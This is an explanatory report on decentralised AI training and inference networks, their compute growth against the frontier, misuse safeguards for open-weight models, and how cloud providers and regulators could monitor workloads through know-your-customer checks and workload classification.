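Pluralis-8B is a better test of household computers, since most of its contributors had consumer GPUs. Avraham and colleagues report that the run lasted 40 days, during which nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. It achieved 63 per cent as much training per unit of computing power as a centralised run on H100 chips. Its error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run.

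Pluralis-8B was impressive engineering, but its output was small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, which for a model of this size is about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A single Covenant-72B peer delivered about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. All the Pluralis machines online at a given moment, including the company's own, therefore did about as much computation as two Covenant-72B peers.

Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". Contributors could host only the model's middle layers, while Pluralis ran the first and last layers on rented cloud machines. Only Pluralis's nodes averaged the contributors' parameters, and a central service decided who could join. The developers settled on a minimum connection speed of 200 Mbps, more than three times the typical upload speed in Epoch AI's example.

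Avraham and colleagues expect larger models to suit this design better, because pipelines need relatively less bandwidth as models grow. An 80-millisecond delay should also matter less when each piece of work takes longer. But larger models also mean longer downloads for new nodes, and extra pipeline stages mean more trips across the internet. The analysis has not yet been properly tested at large scale. The company's next run, Pluralis-13B, used less compute than Pluralis-8B and tested new software that passes work directly between peers.

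### Claims of something larger

0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, says in a press release that it trained a 107-billion-parameter model with the telecoms company China Mobile in July 2025, eight months before Covenant-72B. It calls this the largest decentralised model on record, but does not say how many tokens the model was trained on, who owned the machines, how many parties took part or whether outsiders could join. It describes the research as peer-reviewed but cites only a preprint server, which doesn't review papers.

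Training a model over 1-gigabit connections does not show that the machines had more than one owner. The announcement does not rule out that 0G Labs and China Mobile controlled all of them, which would make the run distributed rather than decentralised. The number of training tokens matters too. Orion-100B processed about 9,000 tokens per second during training, so it would have needed nearly four years to train on as much text as Covenant-72B. 0G Labs announced in March 2026 that it had begun retraining its model in public and would release the weights, but the claim is hard to use as evidence until outsiders can examine the result.

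The most ambitious plan came from Bittensor, where the people who took over Covenant AI's project after it left the network in April 2026 promised a model with a trillion parameters. BlockEden reported a target of mid-to-late May, but no such model appears to have followed. TAO Daily's *128 Strangers, 5 Minutes, 5 TAO, One Model* describes a run with 3 billion parameters across 128 people's machines, and the project has published Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, a model produced through an open competition.

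TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live* describes a competition in which contestants submit improved versions of the current best model, and whoever has the lowest error takes the whole reward. This spreads the work among people who don't know one another, but it doesn't combine their machines into one large training run, so each contestant has only the compute they can obtain. The competition could produce good small models without much progress towards a trillion-parameter one.

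A much larger open project is under way on a conventional cluster. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces a model that will train on 18 trillion tokens, using compute donated by the foundation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token. Training should take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP over three months, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run uses eleven racks of 72 chips each, and its total compute would be nearly six times that of Covenant-72B. Marin publishes its code, data and training logs as it goes, so people who want open AI development don't necessarily need a decentralised network.

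### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI found that the compute in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Frontier training was growing about 5 times a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and the time needed to close it would be:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(4)

If the gap is exactly 1,000-fold, decentralised runs would take five years to catch up. Epoch AI's estimate of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, so the difference is probably due to rounding. Either way, decentralised runs would catch up in 2030 or 2031.

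Epoch AI doesn't expect twenty-fold annual growth to last five and a half years, because the networks would need so much hardware. Compute would have to grow about 14 million times, from 6 × 10²³ FLOP, the top of Epoch AI's range for decentralised runs in 2025, to nearly 10³¹. Even with that much compute, a network would produce a worse model than a centralised one of the same size, because infrequent and compressed communication reduces quality.

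Decentralised runs have since fallen behind this trend. At 20 times a year, the largest should have reached about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October 2026. No run since Covenant-72B has come close, and the two finished Pluralis runs were much smaller. Between INTELLECT-1 in late 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, the largest run grew about eightfold, or roughly 5 times a year. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but if the networks keep growing at the same rate as the frontier, they will not catch up with it.

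Leading companies seldom publish their training compute, so the size of today's largest runs is harder to know exactly. If frontier training compute has continued to grow fivefold each year, the largest runs are now about 3.5 times bigger than in December 2025, and the gap between them and decentralised runs has widened to a factor of several thousand. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta can train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, it could do all the computation for Covenant-72B in about 26 minutes.

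The batch sizes and round times that Lidin and colleagues report for Covenant-72B imply that its network ran at about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which makes Fairwater more than 4,000 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would make Fairwater only about 300 times as fast. That estimate seems too high, because the run would have taken six days at that speed, and it took months. Epoch AI may have used the chips' theoretical speed, or included machines that did not contribute to the run.

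### Folding@home and Bitcoin as yardsticks

To estimate how large a decentralised network could become, Epoch AI looks at how large such networks have been in the past. Folding@home is the biggest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, this comes to:

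2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI compares this amount of compute to that used to train GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus. It is about 44 times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but only a fifth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order.

The calculation is generous because it assumes that every machine would run at its peak rate for 100 days and spend no time on communication. Folding@home's tasks also need much less communication between machines than training does. The project peaked in 2020, when volunteers wanted to help with COVID-19 research. People may be less enthusiastic about helping to train a language model, so a training network would probably have to pay its participants.

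Bitcoin shows how much hardware a decentralised network can attract by paying its participants. Epoch AI estimates that the network has about $30 billion of equipment and buildings, based on its total speed and what one mining company spends to add capacity. The same money would pay for an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, enough for a frontier run in December 2025. The comparison is only financial, because Bitcoin's specialised chips cannot train a model. It also assumes that a training network could offer rewards as attractive as Bitcoin's, which none has come close to doing.

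Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralised runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. Three to six years looks too long, because at the current rate of 20 times a year, growing by a factor of 50 takes about 16 months and growing by a factor of 5,000 takes less than three years. The networks would then reach the size of Bitcoin well before 2030 but still be far behind the frontier, which would also have advanced.

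The supply of AI chips does not rule out larger decentralised networks. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s, while the largest data centres hold the equivalent of about 300,000, less than 2 per cent of the total. Many of the other chips may be idle for long periods. But most belong to companies with their own plans for them, and Epoch AI thinks a decentralised project could get access to only a fraction.

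### The optimists' case

Supporters of decentralised training think these comparisons underrate it. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, calls decentralised networks a third competitor to the United States and China that is closing the gap faster than either. It compares data centres to the mainframes that personal computers displaced. It argues that a network can use machines people already own, wherever electricity is cheap, without needing as much power as a small city, and that developers have already overcome the objections about feasibility, cost and scale.

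The article makes a good point about electricity, since power constrains the largest companies too. The evidence for its other claims is weaker. It describes Pluralis training its 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of GPUs "entirely outside a corporate data center", but Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes, and Pluralis says its runs include machines rented from major cloud providers.

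Cruz makes a more careful case based on cost. Orion-100B ran on older chips that rent for $1.25 an hour each, at about 65 per cent of the speed of an equivalent cluster in one place. Splitting a model among single GPUs lets people who could not afford a Covenant-72B node take part. Macrocosmos also hopes to use machines that owners rent out at discounts of up to 90 per cent in return for the right to reclaim them at short notice.

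So far, though, the savings are mostly in the price of joining. The 48 GPUs cost about $60 an hour and delivered around 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s while training, so each dollar bought about as much computation as it did in Covenant-72B. The run also used reliable machines that the company had chosen. When Macrocosmos opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to everyone in June 2025, overload and attacks brought it down almost immediately.

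The argument that decentralised networks could catch up is stronger if growth at the frontier slows. Companies cannot multiply their training compute by five every year indefinitely, and a network that kept growing 20-fold a year would close a 1,000-fold gap with a stationary frontier in a little over two years. Better algorithms and cheaper chips also help small developers do more with a fixed budget. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects decentralised models not to trail very far behind in capability, despite the difference in compute.

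Decentralised networks also do not need to match the frontier to concern regulators. A dangerous capability remains dangerous after the leading companies have moved past it, and the compute needed to reach it falls as methods improve. Epoch AI concludes that if enforcing a rule depends on training taking place in large data centres, decentralised training limits which models the rule can cover. Such a rule already cannot cover models trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and a network the size of Folding@home could raise that limit to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

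## Running models on independently owned machines, and misuse by their users

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. A small open-weight model fits on a single gaming card, and several owners can split a larger one among their machines, although users then wait longer for answers. These networks mostly run open-weight models, which people can also run without a network. This makes safeguards against misuse weaker than at a company with a closed model, but it also limits how much the network adds to the danger.

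### Three ways to run a model outside a large data centre

The simplest way to run a model is on one's own machine, where the main constraint is memory. According to Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), Llama 2 13B takes up 26 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, slightly too much for a gaming card with 24 gigabytes, and Llama 2 70B takes up 140. Rounding the weights to 4 bits shrinks the larger model to about 35 gigabytes. But *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a compressed model can still be too big for a consumer GPU, and that too much compression makes its answers less accurate.

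An owner can also keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copy them to the GPU as needed, which is called offloading. This is slow because the model needs all its layers for every token. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best case for BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, the weights take up 176 gigabytes, and a fast connection to the GPU carries 32 gigabytes per second, so each token takes at least 5.5 seconds.

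The second way is to rent a whole GPU through a marketplace. The customer has sole use of the machine and can install any model. Consumer cards are cheap to rent. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, assume $0.56 per GPU per hour, based on two providers of this kind. A customer who needs more memory can rent several GPUs with fast links between them in one server. The model then runs about as it would on a hyperscaler's machines of the same type.

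The third way is to split one model among machines that belong to strangers. Borzunov and colleagues' Petals is an early example. Not every decentralised network does this. *PolyLink* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each participant runs a whole model, on one device or several of their own, and the network passes each request to one participant, so each answer comes from one owner's equipment.

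### How Petals works

Petals applies pipeline parallelism to a finished model:

1. Each server loads as many consecutive layers as its GPU can hold, choosing those for which the network is shortest of capacity. It announces them in a directory that the machines maintain jointly.
2. The user's program, called the client, measures the delay to the available servers and picks the fastest chain that holds every layer.
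3. The client sends the prompt through this chain as lists of numbers, converts the last server's output into a token, and repeats the trip for the next one.

Servers store their earlier calculations for each conversation, so they need to send only the newest token's data to the next server. For a model as wide as GPT-3, that is about 24 kilobytes per hop. According to the first paper on the system, *Petals* (2022), a server needs only 8 gigabytes of GPU memory and a 100 Mbps connection.

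Volunteers' machines often disconnect, so the client keeps a copy of what it sent to each server and uses it to bring a replacement up to date. Borzunov and colleagues tested this with a smaller model by making one transfer in a hundred fail. When generating 128 tokens, Petals produced 3.4 tokens per second, compared with 0.18 for a method that restarted after every failure.

### Why each user waits

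Every token has to pass through all the nodes before work on the next one can begin. Prime Intellect therefore estimates the network delay per token as the number of nodes multiplied by the delay between them. With ten nodes and 50 milliseconds per hop:

10 × 50 ms = 500 ms, or half a second per token

At two tokens per second, an answer of 500 tokens takes over four minutes. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would need nearly three hours. Faster GPUs would not help, because the formula already leaves out calculation time. In Prime Intellect's example, two nodes 100 milliseconds apart can produce at most five tokens per second for one user. Prime Intellect puts the theoretical limit for Llama 2 13B on a single H100 at 121 tokens per second.

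Measurements suggest that the formula, if anything, underestimates the time per token. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on twelve virtual servers and raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, or about 50 each way. The time per token rose by about 0.95 seconds, from 0.8 to 1.75, whereas the formula predicts an increase of at most 0.6 seconds. On fourteen real servers in Europe and North America, each token took 1.2 seconds.

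Serving many users at once makes much better use of the machines. To produce a token, a GPU has to read all its weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the calculation. Once it has read them, it can apply them to dozens of conversations in nearly the same time as one. If B is the number of conversations, the limit on total output is:

tokens per second = B ÷ (number of nodes × delay per hop)

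With 32 conversations, the ten-node network could produce 64 tokens per second in total, but each user would still get two, because each of their tokens still has to pass through the same nodes. Chen and colleagues measured a similar result with their system, BloomBee, which produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about two each, on three GPUs with the links slowed to 20 Mbps. Petals also showed this pattern when ten people used BLOOM at once on ten consumer GPUs with fast links. Total output was about seven times that of a single user, but each person got 1.17 tokens per second, compared with 1.65 for someone using it alone.

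Memory limits how many conversations the machines can handle at once, because they have to store the earlier calculations for each one. Prime Intellect estimates that 4,096 tokens of conversation with Llama 2 13B take up 3.35 gigabytes, so a GPU with 80 gigabytes can handle only 15 such conversations at once. Adding nodes makes room for more, but the data then has to pass through more machines. Prime Intellect calculates that adding nodes increases total output only if the calculation for each token takes longer than a hop between nodes, which is seldom true over the internet.

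Speculative decoding could speed up individual answers. A small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, which saves trips through the network. But the predicted tokens are extra data to send. BloomBee discards the least promising ones early, but the technique still helped only at data-centre network speeds, and the software switched it off at 500 Mbps and below.

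Chen and colleagues had more success dividing a batch of requests into smaller groups, so that some can be sent between machines while the GPUs process others. This raised total output by 39.5 per cent on the 20 Mbps links but made no difference on the fastest ones. Prime Intellect had argued that such schedules cannot help. The two claims are compatible, because Prime Intellect assumed that only delay mattered, whereas limited bandwidth causes most of the wait on a 20 Mbps link.

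### Which workloads suit these networks

These limits favour work that is not needed immediately. Chen and colleagues designed BloomBee for jobs such as processing large collections of documents and writing automated reports. Prime Intellect lists generating training data, testing models and producing attempts for reinforcement learning. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, add translation, data labelling and background tasks for AI agents. They would start with models that fit on one consumer GPU, which avoids the delay between nodes, and with data the customer is willing to let strangers read.

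Owners also have a financial reason to prefer batches. Lin and Zhang use the published prices of BeeNet, a small network running in 2026, to calculate that an owner earns 5.6 US cents per million tokens. If the card serves one request at a time at 100 tokens per second, electricity costs 7.8 cents per million tokens, so the owner loses money. At 400 tokens per second, which requires a batch, electricity costs 1.9 cents. A network therefore needs a steady supply of work as well as idle machines.

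The clearest large-scale use so far is the reinforcement learning run for INTELLECT-2. Most other evidence comes from trials, such as Liu and colleagues' test of PolyLink on 20 devices contributed by universities. Chen and colleagues say that BloomBee is in use for several real purposes but do not name them where they make the claim. Volunteers kept a public Petals network running, which shows that the method works outside a laboratory but not that many people prefer it to a commercial service. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) notes that Parallax, a newer system for scattered consumer GPUs, cut the longest delays by up to 2.6 times compared with other decentralised systems.

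### Handing over four powers

Lin and Zhang think that a useful service needs somebody answerable for it at the start. They therefore divide control of a network into four powers, which an operator gives up in stages:

1. **Owning compute.** Independent owners supply the GPUs, while the operator admits them, hands out the jobs and answers for delivery and payment.
2. **Writing history.** Owner and operator both sign a receipt for each job. The receipts go into a public log that outsiders monitor, so the operator can't quietly change or delete them.
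3. **Judging work.** Public random numbers decide which jobs to check, and auditors independent of the operator check them.
4. **Releasing value.** Several operators accept the same receipts, verdicts and penalties, so that owners no longer depend on one company to pay them.

Progress on one of the powers does not bring progress on the others. The design also lists evidence to publish at each stage, such as the share of jobs that independent owners run.

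Paid owners might cheat by running a smaller model than the customer ordered. Checking every answer would cost about as much as producing it again, so the design relies on occasional audits and large penalties. An owner's pay stays locked for a period such as seven days, and an owner caught cheating loses all of it. Leaving out any deposit, cheating does not pay on average if:

p × d × E ≥ g

Here p is the chance of an audit, d the chance that an audit detects cheating, E the locked earnings and g the gain from cheating on one job. An owner who completes 2,000 jobs a day has the pay for 14,000 jobs locked after a week. If g is at most the price of one job and d is 90 per cent, auditing about one job in 12,600 is enough.

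The system also has to avoid punishing honest owners. Lin and Zhang calculate that if honest owners would tolerate losing 1 per cent of their income to mistakes, audits must wrongly accuse them in fewer than 0.9 per cent of checks. This may be difficult, because two honest runs of the same model on different hardware can produce different text. Lin and Zhang leave it as an open problem.

Lin and Zhang present BeeNet as an early example of the first stage. According to the operator's documents, which Lin and Zhang could not verify, BeeNet pays owners in internal credits, holds their earnings for seven days and checks some of their work. Lin and Zhang received answers to all 32 requests they sent the network. However, every request in the main test carried the same cluster label, so the test does not show that independent owners did any of the work. BeeNet is therefore weak evidence even for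 the first of the four stages.

None of the four powers includes deciding which requests the network should refuse. "Judging work" means checking whether the owner ran the right model, not whether the customer had a harmful purpose. The design mostly protects customers and owners from each other and from the operator. An operator could still refuse harmful requests during the early stages. This would become less effective once several operators shared the same owners, because a customer banned by one operator could go to another.

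### Safeguards at the point of use

A company that serves a closed model from its own computers has several ways to limit misuse. It can require an account and payment details, which tie requests to a customer. It can run filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and ban customers who keep making dangerous requests. It can also give a few vetted customers access to a powerful new model before anyone else. The model itself is usually trained to refuse some requests.

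*Beyond Training* reviews twenty controls on the use of finished models and finds that the technology for fifteen is already in commercial use. That finding assumes a cooperative provider and users of low or medium ability. None of the twenty was adequate against a provider with the resources of a state, and the paper treats people running open-weight models on their own machines as a gap in coverage. It also distinguishes safeguards inside the model, which fine-tuning (further training on a small amount of data) can remove, from safeguards around the model, which a platform can keep in place.

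The table shows what is likely to remain of each safeguard in other settings.

| Safeguard | Network with an operator | Peer-to-peer network | Own or rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | If the operator requires them | Often only a cryptographic key, which users can replace at no cost | None for the model, though a marketplace may require one for the rental |
| Filters | If the operator installs them | Only where individual owners install them | Only if the user installs them |
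| Bans | The operator can refuse a customer | One owner can refuse a user, but others can accept | A marketplace can end the rental |
| Staged access | No, because the weights are already public | No | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes, unless someone supplies an altered model | Yes, unless someone supplies an altered model | The user can replace or alter the model |

A network's ability to control misuse depends more on whether it has an operator than on how many people own its machines. A network that sends every request through one company's gateway can use accounts, filters and bans much as a central service does, even if the GPUs belong to thousands of people. But its users can switch to another copy of the same model. When a company with a closed model bans a customer, that customer loses access to the model, at least until they open another account.

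Filtering is especially hard on a network like Petals, where servers receive lists of numbers instead of text. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever hosts the first layers may be able to recover the user's input, so an owner there could in principle check requests. An owner with only middle layers would find this harder. Petals also lets users fine-tune a model without holding it, by keeping a small set of extra parameters on their own computers. The servers treat these like any other input. This helps researchers, but it also makes a model's trained refusals an unreliable safeguard on such a network, even when every server holds the original weights.

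### What a network adds once the weights are public

Borzunov and colleagues say they foresee no direct harm from Petals, because the models it can run are already widely available through other means. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The model's weights are public.
2. Anyone who would misuse the model on a network could run it without one.
3. The network does not make the model more capable.
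4. So the network adds no risk.

The first premise is true of any network that runs a published model. It might not be true of a model that a network trained in pieces, if no participant ever held all the layers. People could then use the model only through the network, which would have to provide any safeguards itself.

The third premise is true of a single answer, since the network runs the same weights. Speed and cost still affect what people can do with the model, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is close to true for a model that fits on a gaming card, because the user can run it at home, get faster answers and keep the prompts away from strangers. A network saves them the trouble of setting it up. BeeNet, for example, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers can easily switch existing programs to it. But this convenience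 adds little for anyone determined to cause harm.

The second premise is much weaker when the model is too large for the user's own hardware. Borzunov and colleagues justify Petals by saying that most researchers lack access to models with over 50 billion parameters because these models need expensive machines. If Petals gives those researchers useful new access, it gives the same access to people with worse intentions. How much it helps them depends on what they could have done without it. The table compares the options using the paper's measurements for BLOOM, and its last column adds the time for a 500-token answer.

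| How one person runs BLOOM | Tokens per second | Time for 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Offloading to one consumer GPU, as measured | 0.04 | Over 3 hours |
| Offloading, best case in theory | 0.18 | 46 minutes |
| Petals on 14 servers across two continents | 0.83 | 10 minutes |
| Three A100 data-centre GPUs in one server | 2.46 | Under 4 minutes |

Petals makes a slow conversation possible, where offloading allows only a few questions a day, and the user needs no powerful GPU. But renting three A100s is about three times as fast as Petals. It would cost less than $4 an hour if each A100 cost about as much as the older chips in the Orion-100B run, which were $1.25 an hour. Petals therefore adds little capability for somebody who can pay, though it may offer access without a payment or an account. Its users have to send their prompts through strangers' machines, which someone planning a crime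 has good reason to avoid. Confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's owner, could weaken that deterrent.

Newer model designs narrow the advantage over offloading. Marin's model uses only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. At 8 bits per parameter, copying those 23 billion to the GPU would take about 0.7 seconds at best, compared with 5.5 seconds for BLOOM. If offloading again ran at about a quarter of its theoretical speed, each token would take about three seconds. This is slow but usable, though the computer would need over 535 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a typical PC has.

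The argument mostly holds for small models and partly fails for large ones. A network such as Petals adds some risk of misuse by people who can't afford to rent hardware or don't want a rental in their name. Marketplaces seem more important because they offer whole machines at full speed, with no filter between the user and the model. In both cases, publishing the weights did more to remove the safeguards than the choice of where to run them. The comparison would change if somebody published a model that had a dangerous capability and needed far more hardware than individuals could rent, but a model that large would also be very slow when split across a network.

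### Evidence of actual misuse

Some users misuse central services. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published reports about accounts they closed for fraud, hacking and covert propaganda. These cases show that accounts and filters do not prevent all misuse, but also that a company with records can find some of it, cut off the people responsible and warn others.

Borzunov and colleagues describe no harmful use of Petals, and Lin and Zhang describe none of BeeNet. This is not good evidence that such networks are safe, because neither group set out to look for misuse, and low numbers of users could also explain the absence. In Lin and Zhang's design, the public log contains receipts and accounts but not prompts or answers, and the service deletes any input kept for an audit once the challenge period ends. These rules protect customers' privacy but would leave an investigator little to examine.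 Counting reported cases would therefore make central services look worse than they are, because they can more easily detect and report misuse.

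## Who can see what a workload is doing

A cloud provider usually knows who its customer is and how much compute the customer uses. It can often infer what kind of job is running, but it normally cannot read the code or the data. In an open training run on a decentralised network, the data and the model are usually public, but the participants use pseudonyms.

The identity of a workload's user, the quantity of compute it uses, its kind and its content are separate facts, and different rules depend on different ones. A regulator can apply a compute threshold knowing only the quantity, but needs to know the user's identity to hold anyone responsible. To find out whether someone is training a model on dangerous biological data, the regulator needs to know something about the content.

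### What a cloud provider knows

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) draws on published privacy policies and interviews with the companies to describe what data cloud providers collect. Customer records typically include names, addresses, payment details and the IP addresses customers log in from, though customers can falsify much of this.

Quantity is harder to falsify, because the provider's own billing system records which chips a customer had and for how long. The provider can then estimate:

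compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision common in training. If a customer rents 1,000 of them for 30 days and utilisation is 34 per cent, the total is about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the whole Covenant-72B run. The provider can refine the estimate with on-chip counters, power readings and traffic volumes. The total is an upper limit for any one job, since the customer may have run several. Egan and Heim (2023) suggest in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the training run itself.

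Cloud providers have indirect evidence of what kind of workload a customer is running. They already record power use and traffic between machines to keep their equipment working, and some also record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. They know less when a customer rents a "bare metal" machine and runs all the software on it, but they still control the network.

A company that runs a finished model for its users receives their prompts and produces the answers, so it can usually read both, but a company that only rents out machines usually can't read its customers' content. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, finds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep their own keys. Amazon's terms allow it to access customers' content only with their consent or when the law requires it.

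### Providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud providers somewhat as they use banks against money laundering. Providers would protect models and data from theft (as "securers"), store information about customers and usage ("record keepers"), check who customers are and whether a workload matches what the customer declared ("verifiers"), and restrict or end access when a customer breaks the rules ("enforcers").

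Record keeping is the easiest of these, because providers already do it for billing. Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, providers would keep most records themselves and hand them to the government after a violation or a legal demand, although regulators might require advance notice of very large training runs. Providers' security is adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a state. Providers can feasibly verify who a customer is and how much computing they use, but it is less certain that they can verify other details.

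### How a know-your-customer check works

Egan and Heim describe the identity check in detail. Their know-your-customer (KYC) scheme would work roughly like this:

1. The government sets a threshold of total compute, at first about the amount used to train GPT-4, and revises it regularly.
2. Each provider adds up its customers' chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
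3. Before a customer reaches the threshold, the provider collects its registration papers and the names of its directors and "beneficial owners", the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it. It checks these against government registers.
4. The customer explains in general terms what the compute is for.
5. The provider compares the customer with high-risk profiles and reports any match to the government. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
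6. The provider keeps records and continues to monitor usage. If a customer reaches the threshold without having passed the check, it loses access.

The scheme looks practical for its intended customers. An order of this size costs tens of millions of dollars and usually involves negotiating with a sales team, so the provider knows about it in advance. Egan and Heim also expect few customers to be near the threshold, because most use far less or far more.

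But the scheme would have missed Covenant-72B even if the run had been centralised, because it was too small. Someone who rented one server for the run's roughly 80 days would have used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, around a 700th of the compute behind GPT-4. If a single customer had rented all the servers from one provider, the total would still have been about a fortieth of the threshold. Decentralisation would matter for a run above the threshold, because each participant could stay far below it. A single customer can create the same problem by dividing a run among providers, which is known as compute structuring.

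Providers might ignore reporting duties if nobody checks on them. US banks largely ignored theirs from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

KYC is also harder to apply to inference, the running of finished models. *Beyond Training* points out that training customers are few and commit to long jobs, whereas inference services receive huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by other programs. Checking individual requests intrudes much more on people's privacy than checking a training run. Stanford CIS's *The SCA Requires a Warrant for AI Users’ Prompts and Models’ Responses* (2026) argues that a US statute, the Stored Communications Act, already requires the government to get a warrant to obtain prompts and responses.

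### Inferring the kind of workload

Heim and colleagues call the attempt to infer a job's type from usage data "workload classification". A frontier training run in 2024 would have used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. Inference looks different, partly because requests and answers continually cross the provider's network boundary.

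Early results in identifying workloads are promising. One dataset from MIT covers over 3,000 jobs on AI chips, and classifiers trained on it identified with 95 per cent accuracy which of ten model designs a job used. Other researchers have classified jobs on large computers from power readings alone. But most of these researchers ran the jobs themselves, on only a few types of hardware, so their data was probably cleaner than a commercial provider's.

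Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs, 20 of which it ought to report, and its classifier correctly classifies 95 per cent of each group. It flags 19 of the 20, but also flags 499 jobs that the provider should not report. Fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged jobs warrant a report.

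The proposed remedy is to look only at customers who have enough hardware for a frontier run, ask them to declare what they are doing, and investigate when the data doesn't match what they declared. This should work reasonably well at the frontier, where a provider has few such customers and can examine each case by hand, but it would not work for thousands of small jobs.

Classifiers also go out of date as training methods change. Covenant-72B participants exchanged large updates with outside systems after every 20 minutes of training. A classifier built on the assumption that training runs have little outside traffic might miss this, although one trained to detect the regular rhythm could find it distinctive. Heim and colleagues expect that disguising a large run would usually make it less efficient, which is expensive at that scale.

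### What confidential computing hides

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing also protects data during processing, using a protected area of the hardware called a trusted execution environment. Code and data are readable only inside this area, so even the machine's owner cannot see them. Before sending anything sensitive, the customer can get a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software it is running. NVIDIA's H100 and recent data-centre processors from AMD and Intel support confidential computing.

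The provider still knows who the customer is, which chips the customer rented and for how long. It can still measure power and network traffic. It mainly loses the ability to read content, which it had mostly promised not to use.

The same hardware could let regulators learn more about a workload's content than they can from providers today. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove, without revealing the model, that it got a particular result on a particular safety test or did not train on a particular dataset. However, nobody has yet fully validated these techniques in commercial use, and they require the customer's cooperation.

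### Resellers and companies with their own data centres

When a provider sells to a reseller, the reseller may be the only one who knows the final customer, so identifying that customer depends on each intermediary keeping honest records. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone who sublets large amounts of compute. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required American providers' foreign resellers to identify their own customers. Shell companies cause a similar problem, because the name on the contract may give little indication of who is in charge.

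A company that trains models in its own data centre has no outside provider to monitor it. Heim and colleagues want such a company to have the same duties as a cloud provider, but it would then be checking itself. They see a similar conflict of interest where a provider has close financial ties to its customer, as Microsoft has with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic. They suggest measures such as whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by the regulator.

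This is a serious limitation, because the companies most likely to train a frontier model have their own data centres or close partnerships with a hyperscaler. Independent providers are most useful for monitoring smaller customers. With centralised computing, the government at least knows which company to ask about a workload.

### Constitutional objections

Lu argues that US law limits how far the government can go in making providers inspect customers' workloads. The first limit is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. It does not apply to a company that inspects its customers' files for its own reasons, but if a law compels the inspection, a court may treat the company as a government agent. Appeals courts have allowed internet companies to scan for images of child abuse partly because the law requires them to report what they find but does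 not require them to search. By analogy, a law requiring providers to report what they already know is probably constitutional, but one requiring them to search customers' data is constitutionally doubtful.

Much then depends on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* cites a 1976 Supreme Court decision that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in records held by his bank. Lu accepts that the doctrine probably covers chip-hours and similar records, just as it covers the numbers a person dials, but thinks encrypted content is different because the Supreme Court has since given stronger protection to the contents of mobile phones and the location data they generate. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds,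 the Government Sees*, an opinion article, reports that the court has also limited broad "geofence" warrants, which police use to search the location data of millions of people. That gives some support to Lu's view, though a company's training data is less personal than somebody's movements.

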